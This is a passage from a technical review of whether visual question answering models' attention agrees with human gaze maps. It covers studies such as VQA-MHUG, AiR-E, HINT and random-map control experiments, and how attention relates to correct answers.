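Agreement between human and model attention on the words predicted correct answers for all five models. Agreement on the image did so for MCAN with grid features, BAN and Pythia, but not for MCAN with region features or MFB. Pythia's result is borderline, because its test statistic of −1.83 passes the 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which can detect a link in only one direction. With 15 tests, one result of that size could easily occur by chance.

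A t-value is a coefficient divided by its standard error. It measures how clear the evidence for a link is, but even a weak link can have a large t-value if there are enough questions. With about 3,900 questions, each counted once, a t-value of −8.32 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.13 in magnitude, which would explain less than 2% of the variation in the scores. Even for MCAN with grid features, agreement on the image only weakly predicts whether a particular answer is right.

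The interaction also changes what the other two columns mean. Unless Sood and colleagues centred the predictors, the value for the image applies to questions where agreement on the words is zero. Such questions are typical for MCAN with grid features but less so for Pythia, whose agreement with people on the words is higher.

Agreement on the image is most strongly linked to correctness for the model with the lowest average agreement, and is not linked to it for the model with the highest. Object detection may partly explain this. ViLBERT's results with unrelated questions showed that the object boxes alone can give a region model fairly high agreement, so differences in its agreement from one question to the next may mostly reflect how well the boxes fit the scene. A grid model doesn't use boxes, so its agreement may depend more on whether it attends to the evidence. BAN does not fit this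 explanation well, because it uses region features and its agreement is still linked to correctness.

### Easy questions can raise both agreement and accuracy

Sood and colleagues conclude that making models' attention to the words more human-like "will improve performance in the five VQA models". The regression cannot establish this, because the things that make a question easy or hard can also affect the maps. If a photograph shows one large dog in the middle and the question asks what animal it is, people will look at the dog, the model will probably attend to it, and the answer is easy. If the question is about a sign behind a crowd, people's maps will differ more, the model may attend elsewhere, and the answer is hard.

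Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 50 of 100 hard ones. Its agreement with the human maps is 0.70 on every easy question and 0.50 on every hard one, whether or not its answer is right. Over all 200 questions, agreement averages 0.63 for right answers and 0.53 for wrong ones. A regression on these data would show a clear link, although agreement is unrelated to correctness among questions of the same difficulty.

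Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, compared several kinds of map with the VQA-HAT human maps and tested whether agreement was higher on questions that their VQA model answered correctly. One map was the same central blob for every image. It agreed more with the human maps when the model was right, by 2.35 standard errors. The blob contains no information about the model's attention, so this difference must come from the questions. The model did better when the evidence was near the middle of the image.

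The model's own attention did worse on this test. Averaged over the heads of the last layer, its maps had a rank correlation with human maps of 0.32 on correctly answered questions and 0.31 on the others, a difference of 0.4 standard errors. The best single head, which Ray and colleagues chose on separate data, had correlations of 0.35 and 0.31, a difference of 3.87 standard errors. Whether a study finds a link can therefore depend on which head it uses. These counts of standard errors are probably too high, because the 3,120 test pairs seem to include most questions three times, once for each person's map.

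Disagreement among people can also lower both scores. If a question has several reasonable answers, the ten annotators will split among them and the model can't score as highly. Three viewers may look at different things, which makes their average map harder to match. Sood and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions on which annotators agreed, but did not eliminate it.

Controlling for question difficulty would help. Sood and colleagues used a difficulty score to select the questions but left it out of the regression. The score would be a reasonable control for Pythia and BAN, but not for MFB and MCAN, because their own results determine it.

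The nine training runs of each model offer a better test. If the runs that answered a question correctly also matched human attention more closely than the runs that got it wrong, the question's difficulty could not explain the difference. No published analysis of VQA-MHUG makes this comparison.

### AiR-E: attention to the objects a question requires

*AiR* measures attention against the objects needed to answer, rather than against a human map, so it can score people and models by the same standard. Each GQA question comes with a program of reasoning steps. The researchers used this program and GQA's lists of objects to work out which objects matter at each step, and took the bounding boxes of those objects. They then calculated a score, AiR-E, in three stages.

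1. They standardised the attention map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as in normalized scanpath saliency.
2. They averaged the standardised values inside each relevant box.
3. They combined the boxes for each step. If attending to any one of several objects is enough, the step's score is that of the best box. If the step involves several sets of objects, as in a comparison, the score is the mean of the sets' scores.

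Suppose the question is whether there is a bag to the left of the girl wearing jeans, and the photograph shows two pairs of jeans, whose boxes score 1.5 and 0.2, and one girl, whose box scores 3.0. The step that selects the jeans scores 1.5, the higher of the two jeans scores. The step that relates the jeans to the girl scores (1.5 + 3.0)/2 = 2.25. A score of 0 would mean that the boxes received no more attention than the average part of the image.

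If a question asks about an object that isn't in the image, no box can be right, so the researchers used up to 20 boxes of objects that often appear with the missing one. Because there could be so many boxes and only the best match counted, a map could score well on these steps without being very precise.

Chen and colleagues report scores for each type of step, along with the correlation between AiR-E and performance across questions. Performance is the share of people who answered correctly or, for models, the score the model gave the correct answer. The model columns below are for two versions of the region-feature model by Anderson and colleagues, one modified to use grid features.

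| Type of step | AiR-E, people who were right | AiR-E, people who were wrong | Correlation, people | Correlation, region model | Correlation, grid model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare objects | 2.72 | 1.86 | 0.329 | 0.217 | 0.237 |
| Query an attribute | 4.17 | 2.03 | 0.282 | 0.331 | −0.017 |
| Verify an attribute | 3.58 | 2.51 | 0.270 | 0.121 | 0.066 |
| Relate objects | 3.58 | 2.38 | 0.210 | 0.058 | −0.170 |
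| And | 2.26 | 1.54 | 0.205 | 0.167 | 0.177 |
| Or | 2.53 | 1.36 | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.082 |
| Select a category | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.134 | 0.003 | −0.084 |
| Filter by attribute | 2.93 | 1.76 | 0.051 | −0.022 | −0.084 |

People who answered correctly attended more to the relevant objects than people who answered incorrectly, on every type of step. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across questions, because most questions have maps from both groups. But the size of the gap is uncertain. The maps for wrong answers are noisier, which lowers their AiR-E by raising the standard deviation in stage 1. The maps for right answers may also include the 479 questions that everyone answered correctly, which are probably easier.

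People who answered correctly looked at more similar places than people who answered incorrectly. When Chen and colleagues used some people's gaze to predict other people's, the area under the curve was 0.895 among those who were right, 0.864 among those who were wrong and 0.872 between the two groups. By contrast, in all six pairs of models they compared, the two models' maps were most alike on questions that both got wrong. For one pair, the rank correlation was 0.698 on those questions, 0.610 on questions both got right and 0.569 when only one was right. Chen and colleagues suggest that conspicuous but irrelevant objects mislead different models in the same way.

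For the models, the link between attention and performance depends on the type of step. Query steps, which read off an attribute such as a table's colour, have the highest AiR-E of any step for the region model (3.24) but the lowest performance (0.287). Chen and colleagues attribute this to poor recognition. Question format probably contributes too, because a question about colour has many possible answers, while one that ends by verifying something has only two. Yet among questions with query steps, better attention went with better performance more clearly than for any other step. This is the same kind of reversal as in the invented example, but across types of step instead of models.

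The results also conflict with those from VQA-MHUG. On VQA-MHUG, image agreement predicted correctness best for a grid model, but in these results the grid model's correlations are mostly near zero or negative. MFB with region features showed no link on VQA-MHUG, but the supplement to *AiR* reports a correlation of 0.370 for the same model on query steps. The studies use different questions, performance measures and standards for judging the maps, so a link found for a model in one study may not appear in another.

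Chen and colleagues also changed the attention of a trained region model directly. Random weights lowered its accuracy by 7.39 points, while weights placed on the correct objects raised it by 8.00. Because the question stays the same, this is much better evidence that attention can affect the answer than a correlation is. However, the weights that helped came from object annotations. Human gaze also includes glances at irrelevant things, so copying it might help less.

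The exceptions show why the link isn't stronger. Some models answered correctly with an AiR-E below 1. In one case, the usual answer to that kind of question happened to be right. In another, the model attended to the wrong boys, but they weren't wearing glasses either. Other answers were wrong despite an AiR-E above 2.5. One model attended to people with a bag but missed the van that the question also involved, and another attended to a small policeman but did not recognise him.

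### The order in which people and models attend

Gaze data record when people looked at each place, so Chen and colleagues could also compare attention with the order of the reasoning steps. They divided the three seconds of viewing into one-second periods and calculated AiR-E for each step in each period.

In the first second, people attended poorly to the relevant objects. In the next, their scores rose for all steps, especially the early ones. In the last second, people who answered correctly moved on to the objects of the later steps, while the gaze of people who answered incorrectly became less accurate. In the example with the bag, someone who answered correctly would look at the jeans, then the girl, then the place where the bag should be.

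Models that compute several attention maps did not follow this sequence. The first map of a stacked attention model already matched the objects of the fourth step, and its later maps added little. In two other models, every map best matched the objects of the third or fourth step and gave little attention to those of the earlier steps.

Chen and colleagues infer that following the steps in order is important for people. The data fit this, but people who fail to find the girl can't look beside her, so a failed search could produce the same pattern. Models may not need to follow the order, because they receive every region at once. A region's vector can also carry information about its surroundings, so a model might identify the right bag without first giving the jeans a high weight. A human map pools all three seconds, including the early steps, so agreement may be lower partly because the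 model skipped steps a person had to take.

### Large models: where they attend and how tightly

Recent studies of large vision-language models compare the models' attention with marked boxes or measure its shape, but do not compare it with human attention maps. They provide evidence on whether attention predicts correct answers, but only indirect evidence on whether agreement with people does.

Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, tested the common assumption that tightly focused attention signals a reliable answer. They tested three open models from 2023 and 2024, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, and measured the shape of each model's attention in two ways. One measure is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* over the attention weights *p*, which is low when a few cells hold most of the weight. The other is the number of separate clusters of strong attention beyond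 the largest. Over 3,090 questions, mostly about counting, spatial relations and whether an object was present, correctness had almost no correlation with entropy (−0.012) or the number of clusters (0.001).

Neither measure depends on where the attention is. In one example, PaliGemma concentrated on a single area of a photograph of a dog on a surfboard, but answered that the dog was not wearing a collar, though it plainly was. The model would have scored just as well if it had focused as tightly on an irrelevant part of the background. The right pattern of attention also varies with the question, since counting three players calls for three clusters and naming one animal calls for one. Pooling different types of questions can therefore cancel out links between the measures and correct answers that exist within each type.

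Attention still mattered for the answers. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of image patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Masking a random 30% for comparison would show how much of this loss comes from hiding those patches in particular. Even if a model depends on the patches it attends to, its attention may not show whether it interpreted them correctly.

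The full maps contain more information than their shape alone. A small neural network given the attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.725. Checking how often ten sampled answers agreed did better, at 0.784. The network may have learned to recognise easy questions by their typical attention patterns, so its success does not show that attending to the right place made the answers correct.

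Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning*, measured how much a model's attention overlapped with a box around the relevant object and compared this with the quality of the model's caption. The rank correlation was 0.28 for a version of InternVL2-8B trained with their method, which adds controlled noise to visual information. They take this as support for improving attention. However, larger objects may be easier both to cover with attention and to describe, and the comparison used caption quality rather than the correctness of answers.

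A correlation of 0.28 means one measure accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. Mann and colleagues found almost the same figure for PaliGemma when they used only the heads that most influenced the output, and presented it as evidence that attention does not predict correctness. The two papers' conclusions differ more than these numbers do.

Studies that use marked regions in question answering also reach different results. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) found that four models, when asked about text in photographs, attended to the correct region about equally strongly whether they answered correctly or not. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), which uses visual puzzles with several options, the model attended more to the correct option than to the others when it was right (0.24 against 0.16), but not when it was wrong. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports that on GQA, models in the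 same series did better if they attended more to the target, and that weakening this attention lowered accuracy.

Much of the difference may come from the kind of error a model makes. Attention to the relevant object will predict correct answers if the model usually fails by missing that object, but it will predict little if the model usually finds the object and then misreads it. Reading small text probably leads to the second kind of error, because a model can locate a sign whose letters are too blurred in its input to read.

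A model's learned expectations can also override what is in the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B an Audi logo with five circles instead of four. The model attended strongly to all five and answered "4". *InCue* (2026) describes a method that strengthens attention to the target while the model is answering, and reports similar failures, such as a model that assumes fire hydrants are red. In other cases, the method made the correct option more likely, but not by enough to change the answer, because the model had started out so confident in a wrong one.

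### How people read attention maps

People who see an attention map tend to assume that a model attending to the right place will answer correctly. Ray and colleagues tested whether seeing the map improves people's predictions. They asked crowd workers to predict, from an image and a question, whether a VQA model would answer correctly, and offered a bonus for accuracy. One group also saw the model's attention map.

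Workers more often predicted that the model would answer correctly when its attention map agreed with the VQA-HAT human map. But the model's agreement was almost the same for right and wrong answers, so it was a poor guide. Workers who saw the model's maps predicted correctly 56.87% of the time, and those who didn't see them 57.18%. With about 3,000 judgements in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

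Ray and colleagues trained a separate component to predict human maps from the model's internal data. Its maps were more human-like and looked more convincing than the original attention maps, but they looked almost as convincing next to a wrong answer as next to a right one. Their rank correlation with the human maps was 0.57 when the model was right and 0.54 when it was wrong.

A map designed to show likely errors was more useful. Ray and colleagues trained another component to predict when the model would fail, and used Grad-CAM to highlight the parts of the image behind that prediction. Workers who saw this map together with the best attention head were right 60.00% of the time. They recognised 60.42% of the model's failures, compared with 49.31% for workers without a map, but they recognised fewer of its successes (59.53% against 64.02%). Some of the improvement on failures therefore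 came from workers trusting the model less overall.

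## What happens when models are trained to match human maps

Easy questions can raise both accuracy and agreement with human maps, so a correlation between the two does not show that one leads to the other. For a more direct test, researchers penalise a model during training when its maps differ from human ones, then compare it on the same questions with a version of the same design trained without the penalty. If attending more like a person helps a model answer, accuracy should rise along with agreement.

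The usual method adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = −log *P*(right answer) + λ Σ *t*ᵢ log(*t*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

The first term is the ordinary answer loss. In the second, *p*ᵢ is the model's attention weight on cell *i*, and *t*ᵢ is that cell's share of the target map. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two maps are identical and grows when the model puts little weight where the target has a lot. The number λ sets how much this penalty counts. In a softmax map, the penalty moves each cell's raw score in proportion to λ(*t*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ), so it raises the scores of cells below their target and lowers the scores of those above it.

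Penalizing a model for departing from human maps makes it harder for the model to fit its training answers, as any extra loss term would, and that alone can change its accuracy on new questions. A good test of whether the human maps themselves matter therefore includes a version trained with the same penalty on meaningless maps.

### Human-like maps for every question

VQA-HAT covers only a fraction of the VQA questions. To get more training targets, Qiao, Dong and Xu, in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, trained a network on VQA-HAT to predict a human map from an image and a question. It computes three rough attention maps and merges them with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. This is the network whose maps scored 0.668 against people's. Simply averaging the three maps gave 0.411, so much of the agreement with people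 comes from the merging step.

They used this network to make maps for all 1.1 million question-image pairs in the second version of the VQA dataset. They then trained an existing grid-feature model, MLB, to match these maps, penalizing squared differences instead of the divergence. Accuracy rose from 61.55% to 61.66% when MLB computed one attention map, and from 61.84% to 61.99% when it computed two. The gain was largest, at about 0.4 points, for questions with numeric answers.

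Qiao and colleagues conclude that human-like attention improves performance, based on gains of 0.11 and 0.15 points reported without error bars. Both gains are smaller than the 0.29 points that MLB gained from a second attention map without any supervision.

The paper also doesn't establish whether agreement rose, because it gives only example pictures for the supervised model and no agreement score. In its equations, the penalty applies to a merged map, while the answer depends on the separate maps before merging. The model could therefore reduce the penalty mostly by adjusting the merging network, with little change to the weights that affect its answers. This makes the result weak evidence either way.

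### Much higher agreement with the same accuracy

Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest test because they measured both agreement and accuracy. Their target maps came from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around objects and described regions. The object map used the boxes of objects whose names matched a noun in the question or answer. The region map used regions whose descriptions shared at least two nouns or verbs with the question and answer. This method produced targets for about 700,000 of a million Visual Genome questions. Each model computed two attention maps, one trained on each kind of target.

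None of the VQA-HAT maps were used in training. But the matching uses the answer, which the VQA-HAT workers also knew, so the two kinds of map should often mark the same objects.

In one version of the MCB model, the penalty's weight stayed at 1 throughout. In the others, it fell from 1 to 0 according to λ(*t*) = ½(1 + cos(π*t*/*T*)), where *t* is the current training step and *T* is the step at which the weight reaches 0. MCB, MFB and MFH all use grid features here and differ mainly in how they combine the image with the question.

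| Model | Agreement with VQA-HAT | Agreement with VQA-X | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 0.276 | 0.261 | 62.27% |
| MCB, constant penalty | 0.580 | 0.396 | 60.51% |
| MCB, fading penalty | 0.517 | 0.375 | 62.24% |
| MFB | 0.276 | 0.299 | 65.22% |
| MFB, fading penalty | 0.416 | 0.335 | 65.36% |
| MFH | 0.354 | 0.350 | 66.17% |
| MFH, fading penalty | 0.483 | 0.376 | 66.31% |

The constant penalty raised MCB's agreement with VQA-HAT to 93% of the human ceiling, but accuracy fell by 1.76 points. With the fading penalty, agreement nearly doubled and accuracy changed by at most 0.03 points. If agreement strongly affected accuracy, such a large increase should have produced a visible gain.

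MFB and MFH each gained 0.14 points of accuracy. Even if the scores used all of the roughly 448,000 test questions, each would have a standard error of about 0.07 points, before any variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues also added about a million Visual Genome questions to the training data and do not say whether the ordinary versions were trained on them too, so gains this small could come from the extra questions.

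They say the constant attention penalty did harm because it came to dominate the loss as training went on. Suppose a question asks about the colour of a cat's ears, and the target spreads its weight evenly over the cat's 40 cells. A model that puts 80% of its weight on the four ear cells, and the rest evenly on the other 36, has a divergence of 1.15 from the target. If it already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, its answer loss is only 0.11. Most of the remaining loss then comes from attending too closely to the ears, and reducing it means mixing in information about the rest of the cat.

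A fading penalty avoids this. It guides attention early in training, when the model hasn't yet learned which cells are useful, and later lets the answer loss determine where the model attends. MCB's agreement with human maps was still 0.517 at the end, so the answer loss did not pull attention back to where it would have been without the penalty. This fits the earlier point that training on answers only loosely constrains where a model attends.

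### Different targets on GQA

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of supervision on GQA, using two models with region features, MUTAN and Anderson and colleagues' UpDown. The table gives accuracy on the first of their two test sets. The last column gives AiR-E, a measure of attention to the objects needed to answer a question, averaged over eight types of reasoning step.

| Supervision | UpDown accuracy | MUTAN accuracy | UpDown AiR-E |
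|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.31% | 50.78% | 2.23 |
| Human-like maps (Qiao and colleagues) | 49.96% | 48.76% | 0.74 |
| Adversarial training | 48.03% | 46.40% | 1.34 |
| Maps mined from objects (Zhang and colleagues) | 52.96% | 51.46% | 1.77 |
| Step by step (AiR-M) | 53.46% | 51.81% | 2.82 |

Training with human-like maps lowered UpDown's accuracy by 1.35 points and MUTAN's by 2.02. It also made UpDown attend much less to the relevant objects. Its score on AiR-E, which measures that attention, fell to 0.74, whereas the gaze of people answering these questions averages 3.01. By that measure, the training made UpDown's attention less like people's, so the loss of accuracy does not show that attending like a person is harmful.

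One likely reason is that the network that generated the maps was trained on VQA-HAT's human-written questions, while GQA's questions are generated by software and involve longer chains of relations. Chen and colleagues add that a single target map has to cover every relevant area at once, which makes attention diffuse.

Training with the maps mined from objects raised UpDown's accuracy by 1.65 points, but its AiR-E scores fell on all eight types of step. Attention targets can therefore make a model more accurate without improving its attention to the relevant objects, so higher accuracy after such training does not prove that better attention was the cause.

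Chen and colleagues' method, AiR-M, supervises a sequence of attention maps. At each step, a recurrent network predicts an attention map and an operation, such as selecting the jeans or relating them to a girl. The targets come from GQA's programs and object boxes. The loss combines terms for the answer, the maps and the operations, and the model answers using the average of its maps. AiR-M raised accuracy by 2.15 points for UpDown, 1.03 for MUTAN and 3.22 for BAN, a model with several attention maps.

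The gain did not come from the attention targets alone. The supplement to *AiR* reports UpDown's accuracy with parts of the method removed:

- 50.33% with step-by-step maps but no supervision of the operations
- 50.01% with the operations but no supervision of the maps
- 52.84% with both, but a single map for all the steps
- 53.46% with both at every step

With either kind of supervision alone, the model scored about one percentage point below the 51.31% it reached without supervision. Apparently, the model needed to learn what to do with the objects as well as where they were. Because the training targets were object boxes, these results are only indirect evidence about how well model attention matches human attention.

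AiR-M's gain is also much smaller than the 8.00 points UpDown gained when Chen and colleagues placed its attention weights on the correct objects by hand. A trained model must predict where to attend for each new question, and its predictions will sometimes be wrong.

Another of their methods, AiR-C, also penalises attention to distracting objects. It selects as likely distractors the three objects mentioned most often in other questions about the same image, excluding any that overlap heavily with the relevant objects. UpDown's accuracy rose from 52.96% with supervision on relevant objects alone to 53.74% with AiR-C on the first test set, and from 53.57% to 53.85% on the second. AiR-E rose from 1.74 to 2.02. AiR-C does not use the dataset's gaze maps from people who answered incorrectly, which would be a more direct source of distractors.

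### Training the influence of each region

A model can learn human-like attention weights and still base its answer on something else. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out that attention weights only determine what reaches the later layers, which can ignore it and give the most common answer for that kind of question. When they masked each box in the image and measured how much the UpDown model's answer changed, the change had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 for importance scores based on gradients.

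Their method, HINT, therefore trains the gradients to match human maps. It works as follows.

1. Each box gets a human score from VQA-HAT: the average value of the human map inside the box, divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside it.
2. Each box also gets a model score, which is the gradient of the right answer's score with respect to the box's features, added up over all the features.
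3. The method finds every pair of boxes that the two sets of scores put in opposite orders. If people ranked box A above box B but the model scores are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, the pair adds 0.3 to the penalty.
4. Training minimises the sum of these penalties plus ten times the answer loss.

Gradients depend on every layer between the boxes and the answer, so this penalty can change the later layers too. Selvaraju and colleagues had human maps for about 6% of the training questions and applied the method to an UpDown model that had already finished ordinary training. On the second version of the VQA dataset, agreement rose from −0.09 to 0.18.

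They tested accuracy on that dataset and on VQA-CP, which rearranges the same questions so that common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in testing. A model that relies on the answers common in training will do badly on VQA-CP.

| Version of UpDown | VQA-CP | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
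| Ordinary training | 39.49% | 62.85% |
| Attention weights trained on human maps | 39.37% | 63.24% |
| Gradients trained on human maps (HINT) | 46.73% | 63.38% |

Training the attention weights to match human maps did not improve accuracy on VQA-CP, while HINT raised it by over 7 points. Selvaraju and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to rely on the same regions as people. But they did not test a model that had the same extra round of training with meaningless maps instead of human ones.

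### The same gains from random maps

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran the missing control experiment in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They trained UpDown with HINT on human maps, on inverted maps that gave the highest scores to the regions people had ignored, and on random scores. They did the same with SCR, a related method whose human targets come from written explanations. SCR penalises a model if the right answer depends more on unimportant boxes than on important ones. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

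| Targets | HINT, agreement on VQA-CP | HINT, VQA-CP | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA-CP | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary UpDown) | 0.011 | 40.1% | 64.4% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Human | 0.102 | 48.2% | 61.3% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| Inverted | −0.005 | 48.0% | 60.3% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 0.051 | 48.1% | 59.5% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Random, new in every pass | 0.057 | 48.1% | 59.4% | 49.2% | 61.5% |

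On VQA-CP, all the targets improved accuracy by practically the same amount, even though agreement depended on the targets. The versions also tended to succeed on the same questions. For HINT, the version trained on human maps and any other version were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to disrupted training. "No" is more common than "yes" in the VQA-CP training set but less common in the test set. Ordinary UpDown learns to favour "no" and gets only 41.1% of yes/no questions right. HINT raised this to 65.2% with human maps and 67.2% with inverted ones. On questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, human maps raised accuracy only from 47.2% to 47.5%. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%, as one would expect if the penalty had weakened the biases the model learned from them.

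To test this explanation, they replaced the maps with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. With the penalty applied to 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9% on VQA-CP, about the same as with either method that used human maps.

The results on VQA v2, where favouring common answers is useful, are less uniform. Every version did worse than ordinary UpDown. With HINT, human maps lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, inverted maps by 4.1 and random maps by about 5, so the content of the maps may have mattered somewhat. With SCR, however, random targets did as well as human ones. The small gain that Selvaraju and colleagues found on this dataset appeared again when training used all the questions, but accuracy fell when training used only the questions with human targets.

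This control tests only small differences in agreement. Even with human maps, HINT's agreement reached just 0.102 on VQA-CP, and for 70% of its correct answers, the most influential box was not among the three that people considered most important. The experiment shows that HINT's gain does not require human maps, but not what would happen if the model's answers depended on the same regions as people's. Agreement rose much more in the MCB results, also without a gain in accuracy, but those results concern attention weights, which can have only a partial effect on a model's answers.

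### Later methods

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, present a method that improves accuracy with real annotations but not with random ones. It combines the answer loss with four requirements, based on which boxes the annotations mark as important:

- The model should answer correctly when it receives only the important boxes.
- It should be uncertain when it receives only the others.
- Its gradients should give the unimportant boxes no influence.
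- Its gradients should match the annotations overall.

The method improved on earlier results by up to 4.7 points on shifted test questions from CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. This is better evidence that information about relevant regions can help. But only the last requirement directly rewards agreement, and the first two work by removing parts of the image, so the gain cannot be credited to agreement alone. Ying and colleagues also tried supervising UpDown's attention weights, but abandoned this after poor early results.

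Across individual questions, Ying and colleagues found that answers were more accurate when the model's importance scores were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible. This could explain why matching the attention weights to people's did so little, but it is a correlation, and easier questions could account for part of it. They also found that measures of whether a model uses the right regions, such as its accuracy on the important boxes alone, predicted accuracy on shifted questions no better than ordinary accuracy did.

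Poor targets may have hidden some of the benefit in other studies. According to *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), researchers usually treat a detector's boxes as relevant if they overlap the annotated location, even if the features inside describe something else. On GQA's training questions, this selects an average of 5.4 objects, while matching by content selects 2.6, so more than half of the boxes selected by overlap are irrelevant. Such errors make real targets more like random ones and shrink any difference between them. The paper also argues that many test questions require information that the features lack, so no model could base its answer on the right region.

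Human-like attention can also be built into a model rather than used as a training target. Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2023) did this for both the image and the words of the question in *Multimodal Integration of Human-Like Attention in Visual Question Answering*. They had earlier found that agreement with human attention on the words predicted correct answers in five models. Their model, MULAN, feeds predictions of human attention from two saliency models, one for images and one for text, into the attention layers of a Transformer. It reached 73.98% accuracy on VQA v2, which Sood and colleagues describe as competitive with similar models, with about 80% fewer trainable parameters than earlier work. This shows that human-like attention is compatible with good accuracy, but measuring its contribution requires a comparison with the same Transformer without the predictions, or with scrambled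 ones.

Higher agreement did not guarantee better answers when Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on human gaze either.

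## Large vision-language models and the choice of explanation method

Most models that have been compared with people compute one or a few attention maps per question and pick an answer from a fixed list. Large vision-language models write answers of any length and compute thousands of attention maps in the process. Researchers who compare such a model with people must either reduce these maps to one or find another way to measure which parts of the image the answer depends on. This choice can affect whether the model's measured agreement with people is positive or negative.

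### Why these models have no single attention map

A large vision-language model converts the image into a grid of vectors and places them in one sequence with the words of the question. It then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, every attention head in every layer distributes its weight over everything earlier in the sequence, including the image. Molmo 7B-D has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so it produces 784 maps of the image per token, or 15,680 for a 20-token answer.

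The heads do different things. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) shows examples in which a model must find an object matching a description. The average map over all heads concentrated on the right object, as it did when the researchers kept only 20 particular heads. Without those 20, the map mostly missed the object, and the model drew its box in the wrong place.

Many heads also put much of their weight on "attention sinks", positions that get high weights despite being unrelated to the text. In the models that Zhang compared with human gaze, two corners of the image had high weights whatever the photograph showed, and Zhang set them to zero before making the maps. People rarely need the corners of a photograph to answer a question, so these sinks lower agreement with human maps without necessarily affecting the model's answer.

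Long answers are a further difficulty because an average over all the words includes many that have little to do with the image. In "This is a clay tennis court", "clay" depends on the photograph, while "is" and "a" would follow from almost any image.

### Searching for the region an answer depends on

Xing, Kuo and colleagues don't use attention weights in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* They adapt an existing method that searches for a small region that makes the model lose its answer when blurred and recover it when only that region is sharp.

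1. The model answers the question from the original photograph.
2. The method gives the model the same answer again with a fully blurred photograph, and calculates how much less probable each token becomes. It keeps the tokens whose probability falls most, leaving out the first token because it mainly sets the form of the sentence.
3. It makes two versions of the photograph from a mask *S*. One is blurred inside *S* and sharp elsewhere, and the other is sharp inside *S* and blurred elsewhere.
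4. It adjusts *S* step by step to minimise

   *f*(blurred inside *S*) − *f*(sharp inside *S*) + a penalty on the size of *S* + a penalty on its roughness,

   where *f* is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens kept in step 2.

As an example of step 2, suppose a model correctly says that Leonardo da Vinci painted a picture. If the first piece of the name, "Leon", has a probability of 0.6 with the photograph and 0.01 with the blurred version, its log-ratio is log(0.6/0.01) = 4.1, and the method keeps it. The next piece, "ardo", is almost certain after "Leon" with either image, so its log-ratio is close to zero and the method drops it. In a similar example from the paper, LLaVA-1.5 named Leonardo when given the painting and Van Gogh when given only a blurred image.

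Xing and colleagues compared the resulting maps with the human maps in VQA-HAT. The rank correlation was −0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.010 and 0.012, respectively. They conclude that the regions these models use can differ significantly from those people attend to, and add that a model's focus doesn't have to match people's.

The overlap is tiny partly because the mask and the human region differ in size. This version of overlap takes the smaller and the larger of the two maps' values at each location, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. A mask with only a fiftieth of the human region's total value cannot score above 0.02, even if it lies entirely within that region.

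Mask size does not explain the negative correlations as easily. Suppose a mask marks a share *k* of the image, only in places people left untouched, and ranks the rest of the image at random. If people sharpened a share *s* of the image and random noise breaks the ties, the expected rank correlation is about −3*ks*. With *s* at 0.28, the lowest average consistent with the human ceiling, a mask covering 5% of the image would score only −0.04. To score −0.20, it would have to cover 24% of the image and still miss everything people sharpened. More probably, the faint values in the rest of the mask were also negatively correlated with the human maps. The paper does not explain why they would be.

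The method also works only when the answer depends on the image, because otherwise blurring the image doesn't affect the answer. For their other analyses, Xing and colleagues kept only the 34% to 47% of questions in each set for which all their models clearly relied on the image. They mention no such filter for VQA-HAT, where many answers are easy to guess.

### Right answers from implausible regions

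Xing and colleagues also sorted 100 examples by whether the answer was correct and whether the model's focus seemed plausible to a person. They included a third model, Cambrian, and five kinds of question. The judgements were subjective, and about 20 examples of each kind are enough to show only large differences.

All three models tended to answer questions about the whole scene correctly and with a plausible focus. On spatial and reasoning questions, they often focused on the right region but still answered wrongly. Cambrian did well at counting, but often with a focus that made little sense to a person. LLaVA-OneVision had the more plausible focus on most kinds of question but was not always more accurate.

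Where a model focuses sometimes helps to explain its error. When asked for the colour of a flower, LLaVA-OneVision focused on the centre instead of the petals and answered "yellow". Attention to the right region could prevent this kind of error, but it would not help a model that already focuses on the right objects and miscounts them.

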